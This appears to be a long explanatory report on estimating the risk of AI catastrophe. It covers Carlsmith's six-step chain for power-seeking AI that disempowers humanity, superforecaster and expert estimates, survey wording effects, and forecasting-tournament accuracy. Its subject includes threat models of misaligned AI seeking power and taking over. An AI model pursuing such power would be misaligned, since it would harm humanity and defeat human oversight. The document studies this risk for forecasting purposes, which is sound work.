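Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. Carlsmith applied the rule to one form of misalignment, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. These systems would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They would also make and carry out plans and understand what they could do with power over people.

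In 2023 Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, put the same six premises to a group of them. Carlsmith reports their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). Both sets of figures are several years old:

| Step, given all the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
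| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
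| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. He took step 1 from Open Philanthropy's research on the pace of AI and invited readers to substitute their own forecast. His 20% doubt at step 2 was mostly about a future in which collections of specialised systems do the work, with no need for systems that plan. He found step 3 the hardest. He expected full control over a system's goals to be very difficult, but thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He put step 4 fairly high because, if people are already building dangerous systems that look attractive, the less careful among them will probably use them. At step 5 he stressed that $1 trillion in damage is far short of disempowering everyone. He had thought little about step 6.

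Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps gives about 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for similar catastrophes that don't fit every step. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which steps he had changed his mind about.

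Readers can update the chain with their own estimates. Someone who now considers step 1 95% likely and keeps Carlsmith's other estimates gets an overall probability of 7.5%. But some of those other estimates may also need to change. At step 3, Carlsmith treated 50 years as a long time for research, which favoured humanity, and systems that arrive early would leave less time.

The main advantage of a chain is that it shows where people disagree. On the first three steps together, the superforecasters were twice as pessimistic as Carlsmith (42% against 21%). On the last three together, they gave 0.5% and he gave 25%, a fiftyfold difference. They therefore disagreed about whether people would contain dangerous systems, and hardly at all about whether anyone would build them. They also disagreed partly about values, since step 6 is a judgement of how bad a world run by AI systems would be. If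 the superforecasters had accepted Carlsmith's 95% for that step, the product of their estimates would have been 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

Carlsmith changed his view only a little in response. He did not find the superforecasters' written arguments persuasive, he doubted that their record carried over to questions this remote, and he already knew that many thoughtful people gave lower numbers than he did. The two sides in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament barely changed each other's views either, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

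Carlsmith's earlier reviewers, mostly philosophers and AI researchers, disagreed much more. The philosopher David Thorstad gave step 3 a probability of 0.1% and arrived at a total of 0.00002%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, put the total above 77%.

### Why a long chain can come out too low

Soares and several other critics think the method itself makes the estimate too low, an error they call the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith accepts that the danger is real and distinguishes several ways it can arise.

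People may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so every added step lowers the overall estimate. Suppose the right probability for each of six steps is 90%, which makes the product 53%. An expert who understates each step by a fifth puts it at 72% and gets a product of 14%, about a quarter of the right answer (0.8⁶ = 0.26). The same habit would give about half the right answer with three steps (0.8³ = 0.51) and 7% of it with twelve. Overstating each of six steps by a fifth would triple the product.

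People may also estimate a later step without properly imagining that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI, and that a catastrophe requires three failures. In a careless world each failure has a probability of 80%, and in a careful one 20%. Someone who doesn't know which world she lives in should give the first failure 50%. But if it happens, the world is probably careless, so she should give the second 68% and the third 76%. Multiplying the three gives a 26% chance of catastrophe. An expert who forgets to update says 50% three times and gets 12.5%, less than half the right answer.

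Finally, a chain covers only one route. Carlsmith points out that people might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, and that systems too simple to meet his definition might seek power. His product is therefore a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. It also leaves out every catastrophe in which AI gives the wrong people power.

It is hard to say how large these errors are in practice. When the superforecasters judged the whole scenario directly, their median was 1%, five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their medians for each step. The gap may reflect the fallacy, but medians can differ this way even when nobody makes a mistake. For example, three forecasters might give the two steps of a chain 10% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 90% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%, but the forecasters' own products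 are 1%, 9% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

Individual answers are better evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave six probabilities that multiply to 44% but put the overall probability at 65%. Most other reviewers' overall probabilities match the product of their individual ones, perhaps because they calculated them that way.

Soares and the forecaster Eli Lifland also object that Carlsmith's chain lists what must go wrong for humanity to lose control, when they think many things must go right for it to keep control. If survival required six successes at 80% each, humanity's chance would be 26% and the risk 74%. So the same reluctance to give high probabilities lowers the estimated risk in a chain of failures and raises it in a chain of successes.

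For a funder, the danger is greatest when only one scenario is broken into a chain of steps. If the foundation's advisers had estimated misalignment through six steps and understated each step's probability by a fifth, while judging the other two scenarios directly, they would have put misalignment at 0.8% instead of 3%, and its share would have been 28% instead of 60%. This mistake is easy to make because the researchers who worry most about a scenario are likely to analyse it in the most detail.

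### What a single overall judgement hides

The alternative is to ask people directly for the overall probability. A direct estimate covers every route to the catastrophe, and organisers can collect it from thousands of people. Carlsmith replies that if a catastrophe requires six things to happen, someone who gives a single number still has to account for all six, and nobody can check whether she did. Bias in multiplying the probabilities of the steps doesn't show that a direct estimate is any more accurate.

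Direct judgement can also err the other way, by overrating a detailed story. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave the higher probability, although the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone. Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as told.

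Stories of AI takeover usually contain many such details. Carlsmith's own scenario struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that most visions of that kind turn out wrong. He also noted that most of his friends and colleagues worried about AI, which made the story sound more natural to him than it might to others. Multiplying the probabilities of each step in a chain at least ensures that every added detail lowers the overall estimate.

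Experts tend to give a catastrophe a higher probability when they list more ways it could happen, as the experiments on unpacked events found. They tend to give it a lower one when they list more conditions that a single route must meet and multiply the probabilities of those conditions.

Carlsmith tried to test his six-step chain by rewriting it as three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, because he had grown used to the six-step version and had deliberately made the two consistent.

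### How wording moves the answer

The largest collection of direct judgements comes from the research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the latest of these in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues took part. Nearly all of them gave a probability for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming that machines one day outperform humans at every task. The organisers also divided them at random among three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

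| Event | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last event is one way the second could happen, so it can't be more likely, yet respondents gave it a higher mean and median probability. By a simple test on the means, chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 survey, with far fewer respondents, had the same medians of 5% and 10%. Naming a cause seems to have made the catastrophe easier to imagine, much as mentioning the invasion of Poland did in the earlier example.

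However, the doubled median exaggerates the effect. Most people answer in round numbers, and the fraction who gave at least 10% varied only between 41% and 51% across the three extinction questions. A modest shift in answers was enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

The first row is odd too. "Extremely bad" covers more than extinction, and the question assumes that very capable machines exist, so the answers should be at least as high as those in the second row. Their mean was little more than half as high. For the first row's question, respondents had to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes, which may have reminded them to leave some probability for the good ones.

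Wording affects the individual steps of a chain as well. The survey asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. A chain like Carlsmith's, which begins with what will be possible by 2070, would therefore start above 50% with the task wording and below 50% with the occupation wording. Asking for a probability by a given year, instead of a year for a given probability, also doubled the median predicted wait for machines that can do every task, from 17 years to 34.

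### Who answers a survey about extinction

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached took part. Two who did not explain why in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, doesn't usually answer such requests from strangers. She suspects that those who do are more junior or keener to make their voices heard.

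Grace and colleagues reply that a response rate of about 10% is normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. They kept the invitation vague so that interest in extinction wouldn't influence who opened the survey, offered participants $50, and found no sign of a large bias when they checked. These points address Mitchell's worry better than Dietterich's, because Dietterich left the survey over its questions.

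Because so many people didn't respond, the survey alone can't show what the whole group thinks. Suppose 45% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If everyone had answered, that share could have been anywhere from 7% to 92%. Nobody believes the extremes, but only information about the people who didn't respond can narrow the range.

Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, a criticism that applies to direct judgements in general. Respondents to the survey did not have to justify their numbers. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Judging by the third extinction question, however, more detail about the cause could well have raised the answers.

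### Percentages or odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it surveyed college graduates about existential risk from AI. Respondents who were asked for a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others saw examples of rare events with their odds and answered in odds. Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

The two groups differed in both the format and the examples, so nobody knows which mattered more. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) disagreed. One argued that the format alone would be enough to produce the difference, because people see percentages in election forecasts and odds in lotteries. Another expected the examples to matter more, and suggested testing percentages with very rare examples against odds with common ones, such as 1 in 2 for a coin toss. Adding two more groups,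 one given odds with rare examples and the other percentages with common ones, would separate the two effects.

A member of the institute's staff wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be weaker among experts, who already had views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Grace and colleagues likewise doubt that their respondents would have given radically lower numbers, since those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher ones. Neither argument shows that the effect would be small. One commenter pointed out that a thousandfold drop among superforecasters would be much smaller than the drop among the public but would still transform the estimates.

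If asking for odds lowered every scenario's probability by the same factor, the total would change but each scenario's share of it would not. Nobody has shown that the factor is the same for every scenario, so organisers should at least use one format and one set of examples throughout. Asking for shares directly also means that experts don't have to estimate tiny probabilities at that stage.

### Checking one route against another

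Because the methods fail in different ways, an expert can use one to check another. Good Judgment had its superforecasters compare the product of their six answers with the total they would have given directly, and say which was higher. The expert can't tell from a gap which number is wrong, so they have to look for its cause.

Suppose that an adviser to the foundation puts misalignment at 3% by 2100. A few days later, without looking at that figure, she estimates four steps (the numbers are invented):

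| Step, given all the earlier ones | First answer | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Companies build AI systems able to overpower people | 90% | 90% |
| Some of the systems they use have goals that nobody intended | 40% | 40% |
| Those systems do serious damage in pursuit of their goals | 30% | 30% |
| People fail to stop them, permanently | 10% | 20% |
| Product | 1.1% | 2.2% |

Her direct judgement is nearly three times the product of her first answers. She checks the steps first, asking whether she estimated each one as if the earlier ones had happened. For the last step she had pictured today's governments and companies, but a world in which AI systems have already done serious damage probably has weak safeguards, so she raises her estimate for that step from 10% to 20%.

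Then she looks for routes the chain missed. People might hand over control gradually, without any serious damage to warn them, so she adds 0.5 percentage points, which brings the chain's estimate to 2.7%. She also finds that her direct judgement had included a coup by generals using obedient AI systems, which the list counts as power concentration. Without the coup, her direct estimate for misalignment is also 2.7%.

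With the other two scenarios at 1% each, misalignment's share is 57%. If she had relied on her first chain alone, it would have been 35%. Real estimates will seldom agree so closely, and an adviser who wants them to agree can always find a step to adjust. She should therefore record both original estimates and the reason for each change. If she can't explain the gap, she should report both figures instead of their average, so that the funder can see how much the result depends on the method.

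## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

Nobody can yet check a forecast of catastrophe by 2100, but many of the people who make such forecasts have also made predictions that can be checked within a few years, such as how well AI systems will do on a given test. Most of the record of these shorter-term predictions comes from two Forecasting Research Institute projects, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 and a monthly panel that began in 2025.

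### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 domain experts. Some accounts swap the figures for the two groups. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI and the rest on biological, nuclear, climate or general long-run risks.

Participants debated 59 questions, on subjects from the price of green hydrogen to human extinction. They first answered alone, then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments with each other only in the later stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts of biological disasters, calls them "probably the best that currently exist in the world".

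The organisers could score forecasts for the years up to 2030 against actual outcomes. For later years they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the answers of other experts and superforecasters. They also gave prizes for well-argued written rationales.

Hadshar, who summarised the AI results together with the institute, gives these medians. A catastrophe here kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive:

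| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts and superforecasters differ most, proportionally, on the nearest date. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', compared with eight times for extinction by 2100.

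Reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted other people's answers, give only limited support to the lower forecasts. Among the top fifth of participants on this measure, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, but the expert figure is based on only five people. Superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and were no better than experts at predicting experts. They are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may already know each other's opinions.

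The experts were not a representative sample either. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk from AI seriously. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

### Why neither side moved the other

After four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's estimates. Karger and colleagues find this hard to explain if participants were weighing the evidence impartially. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they faced no risk of an embarrassing result for decades. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

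Some participants had simpler explanations. By the time the two groups met, people had been forecasting for months and their effort was fading. One participant doubted that anyone changes their mind about such complex subjects in a comment thread. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who worried about AI more than most of his peers, thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions by asking each person to work on at least 15. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. He also met many superforecasters who suspected that recent progress in AI was hype.

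The blogger Scott Alexander quotes McCluskey at length in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). He adds that the institute questioned a few forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that most of them kept their earlier answers. By then, GPT-4 had reportedly cost $63 million to train. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 had been $35 million.

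### The 2025 scoring

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled (this count apparently treats each date within a question separately). The institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). A summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, lists the probabilities that each group had given to what AI systems went on to achieve:

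| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran an earlier experiment between 2021 and 2023, collecting forecasts of AI performance on MATH and other tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress in that experiment too.

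The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. How strongly this favours the experts depends on how independent the results are. If they were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four had largely the same cause, the rapid improvement of large language models. If they count as a single surprise, the odds are only about 3 to 1. The correct figure is somewhere between these two.

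The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI.

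The groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about quantities that move slowly or unlikely events that did not happen, and the rules are hard to beat on those. Tetlock had found something similar in his study of political forecasts from the late 20th century. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) notes that specialists in that study had trouble beating base rates and were barely better than experts from other fields. The success of the no-change rule should give little reassurance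 to a funder worried about catastrophes, because the rule scores well on unlikely disasters until the year one happens.

Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which would lift an average participant to roughly the 84th percentile. There is weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend.

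### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

Neither group had the better record on these questions, so the foundation with $10 million to spend cannot choose between them on that basis. The institute also compared individuals, sorting them into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and comparing their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A funder can therefore infer almost nothing about how dangerous someone thinks AI is from how well that person forecast the short-run questions.

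This could mean that skill and views on risk are unrelated, or that 38 questions measure skill too poorly to reveal a relationship. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3, and that 30% of the variation in people's scores comes from skill and the rest from luck. The expected observed correlation is then 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16. With 169 participants, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so the study would miss the true relationship about two times in five. Among the 30 or so AI experts, even an observed correlation of 0.35 would not be statistically significant.

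The questions also overlap, as the AI results did. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of r, the questions provide as much information about a person's accuracy as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent questions. With an average correlation of only 0.1, 38 questions are equivalent to about eight independent ones.

The narrow range of skill among participants also makes a correlation harder to find. The organisers had chosen nearly all of them for a strong forecasting record or for their expertise, and those who dropped out had probably been less committed. If the remaining participants are about equally good, luck decides most of the ranking, so the ranking can correlate only weakly with anything else.

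The result is therefore weak evidence that skill and risk estimates are unrelated. It does weaken the common argument that the superforecasters' lower risk estimates should be believed because superforecasters have the better record. On the questions that have settled, their record was no better than the experts', and on AI it was worse. The experts' AI scores don't lend much support to their own risk estimates either, because a forecaster can be less wrong about mathematics tests and still be badly wrong about extinction.

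Even a strong correlation would not show that short-run accuracy extends to events decades away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls this an open problem, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, sees a similar problem for AI systems that make forecasts.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, but they will provide little direct evidence about risk. If no AI catastrophe has happened by then, that will favour the superforecasters' forecast of 0.01% over the experts' 0.35% by a factor of only 1.003. A better test is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters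 by 1.09 to 1. But the question is about what AI can do, so a yes would not settle how dangerous it is.

### From underestimated progress to underestimated risk

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did, and they also gave lower estimates of AI risk. Many people conclude that the first mistake explains the second, so that the risk estimates should go up. To see how far this works, one can split the estimate in two:

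P(catastrophe) = P(highly capable AI in time) × P(catastrophe, given such AI)

(This ignores catastrophes that weaker AI could cause.) Someone who expects progress to be too slow will set the first factor too low. The second may also be too low, since AI that arrives early leaves less time to make it safe. Some of the teams in the tournament did justify low estimates by arguing that sufficiently advanced AI might not arrive by the deadline, or that further progress would need new breakthroughs. A survey after the tournament also asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (These medians cover only the people who answered the later survey, and its definition of extinction was less precise.)

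Disagreement about progress may account for a fair part of the gap between experts and superforecasters, but their medians still differ by a factor of three to six when both groups assume the same progress. Before they assumed AGI, the experts' median was nine times the superforecasters'. When both groups assumed it, the experts' median was six times as high. When they instead assumed "transformative AI", defined in the survey as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, the experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 1%.

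The remaining disagreement is about what capable AI would do and how people would respond. The more sceptical participants doubted that AI could reach people in remote places or would have a reason to kill them. They expected humans to defend themselves, and AI to strengthen security as well as weaken it. A high score on a mathematics test is little evidence for or against these views. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports much more agreement among participants about near-term AI developments than about AI risk, which suggests that risk estimates do not follow mainly from expected progress.

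The correction is also limited in size. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's six steps in 2023 already put an 80% probability on the first, that the relevant AI systems would become possible and affordable by 2070. Raising it to 100% would increase the product of the six probabilities by only a quarter. A larger correction requires an argument that early arrival also makes the later steps more likely.

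The median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among the tournament's AI experts in 2022 and, after several years of surprises, 10% in the institute's 2026 survey, even though the 2026 question assumed rapid progress. The two groups were made up of different people, and the earlier one included many who had attended effective altruism meetups, so the comparison can't show that anyone failed to update. But it gives no sign that faster progress has led experts as a whole to much higher estimates for this century.

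Some people who worry a great deal about AI have good short-run forecasting records. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the organisation's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 entrants in a 2025 forecasting survey. Daniel Kokotajlo, who came 41st, was the reviewer who had put the overall probability of Carlsmith's scenario at 65%. The three did especially well on a cybersecurity test on which progress was faster than the combined forecast. They did worst on two other tests, on which they had predicted too much progress, so shifting every forecast toward faster AI would not have reliably improved accuracy. However, the organisation named only staff who had agreed to be named, and those with poor results may have been less willing.

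A forecaster who accepts that she has underestimated AI progress should therefore raise her probability for the steps that depend on it, and reconsider the later steps assuming AI arrives sooner. She should not multiply her whole risk estimate by a "surprise factor", because that would treat the mathematics tests as evidence about things they did not measure.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

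The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to keep a continuous record, and will run monthly surveys, called waves, until 2028.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. According to *Introducing LEAP*, they are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute compares them with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Not everyone answers each time, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had replies from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters.

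For uncertain quantities, panellists estimate a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. This lets the organisers measure how much of the total variation comes from individual experts' uncertainty (49% in Murphy and colleagues' study) and how much from disagreement between experts (51%). Profession explained little of the disagreement. Of 408 comparisons between types of expert, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, not far above the 5% expected by chance.

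Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the one closest to reality. Someone certain that 23% of panellists, a minority, would choose it would have given the same answer. The institute corrected its wording after readers pointed this out, but the figure still circulates as a probability, for instance in AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*.

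### How the panel's forecasts have changed

In its first wave, in the summer of 2025, the panel forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the average answers of people who took part both times:

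| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 points to 0.17. The more sceptical group moved toward the other, which did not happen in the tournament. It probably moved because of what AI systems did in those months, since panel members answer a survey and don't debate each other. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more than that.

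On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, under a demanding definition that covers nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Funders therefore can't assume that superforecasters are still the more sceptical group about capabilities, as they were in 2022.

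### What had happened by late 2026

The accuracy results so far cover single questions, not the panel's whole record. The clearest miss is on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems. The forecast was still too low, but measured against those three, the jump to five was smaller than it looked.

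The second example comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It measures the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that a system completes 80% of the time. In spring 2026 the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The median expert also gave even odds that the record would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same odds for 2028. Both dates look too late, because by December 2026 AI systems often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although they may not have done so 80% of the time.

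The largest surprise was in mathematics. In August and September 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems of which mathematicians had solved only one. A quarter of experts put the chance above 81%, and a quarter put it below 30%. Live Science (September 2026) reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

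The experts did not expect the event to happen when it did, though giving a 60% chance to something that then happens is not a mistake in itself. If they had spread their 60% evenly over the period, each year would have had about a 4% chance, and most of them presumably thought the later years more likely than the first.

These examples all suggest that forecasters are too cautious, but early results exaggerate how often this happens. A forecast that the best score will be 33% by 2030 can be proved too low as soon as a system beats it, but it can't be proved too high until 2030. If a panel made 100 perfectly calibrated forecasts of this kind, systems might beat ten of them within a year, and every error visible by then would be an underestimate. The tournament's benchmark questions had fixed dates that have passed, so they are better evidence of a real bias. To judge whether LEAP's forecasts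 are biased, one would need to know how many have reached their deadlines and how those turned out, including any that weren't surprising enough to be written about.

### Which scenario shares these records inform

The tournament's forecasts do show how much of the total risk comes from AI rather than other dangers. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% overall and 0.38% from AI, which gives AI a 38% share. For catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, they put the risk at 9.05% overall, with 2.13% from AI (a 24% share) and 4% from nuclear weapons (a 44% share). AI ranked above nuclear war as a cause of extinction but below it as a cause of these catastrophes. The shares are approximate because participants estimated the totals separately and the figures are medians.

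When the organisers asked participants to divide an extra $10,000, both groups gave AI the largest part, although the superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. When the organisers asked after the tournament how to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first. Hadshar suggests that they thought existing spending on AI risk was too low.

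Neither project provides shares for misalignment, misuse and power concentration. LEAP came closest in its ninth wave, which covered global catastrophes, rising authoritarianism and cybercrime, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. But these categories overlap, so one cannot turn their probabilities into shares.

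The accuracy records can still affect the shares indirectly, through the pace of progress. Suppose the foundation's advisers had based their 3% for misalignment and 1% for power concentration on a 60% chance that AI able to replace most human workers arrives in time. After the surprises of 2025 and 2026 they raise that to 90%, which multiplies both risks by 1.5. They leave misuse at 1% because they think weaker systems are enough for it:

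| Scenario | Probability before | Share before | Probability after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 3% | 60% | 4.5% | 64% |
| Misuse | 1% | 20% | 1% | 14% |
| Power concentration | 1% | 20% | 1.5% | 21% |

The total risk rises from 5% to 7%, but no share moves by more than six points, which is less than the 7.5 points misuse gained when the organisers split it into three items. The advisers' assumption about misuse matters more here than the exact size of their error about progress. If faster AI makes misuse more likely by the same factor as the other risks, the shares do not change.

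## Running a structured panel of experts

The foundation cannot tell from the forecasting records whose estimates to adopt, and no published survey gives shares for its three scenarios, but it can convene its own panel. In a structured elicitation, organisers follow a fixed procedure for getting probabilities from experts, which is meant to limit bias and record the experts' reasons. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) complain that natural resource managers often use informal and largely untested procedures, despite evidence that structured ones improve judgements.

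A survey of experts is not necessarily a structured elicitation. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) advise against mailing a questionnaire to many experts and hoping that enough reply.

### Choosing and briefing the members

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* explains that organisers usually want members with different backgrounds, who can share information and question one another's reasoning. With AI scenarios, the mix of backgrounds can also change the result directly, because people often work on the danger they consider most serious. Suppose misalignment specialists attribute 70% of the total risk to misalignment on average, and everyone else attributes 30%. A panel of eight specialists and four others will average 57%, while a panel of four specialists and eight others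 will average 43%.

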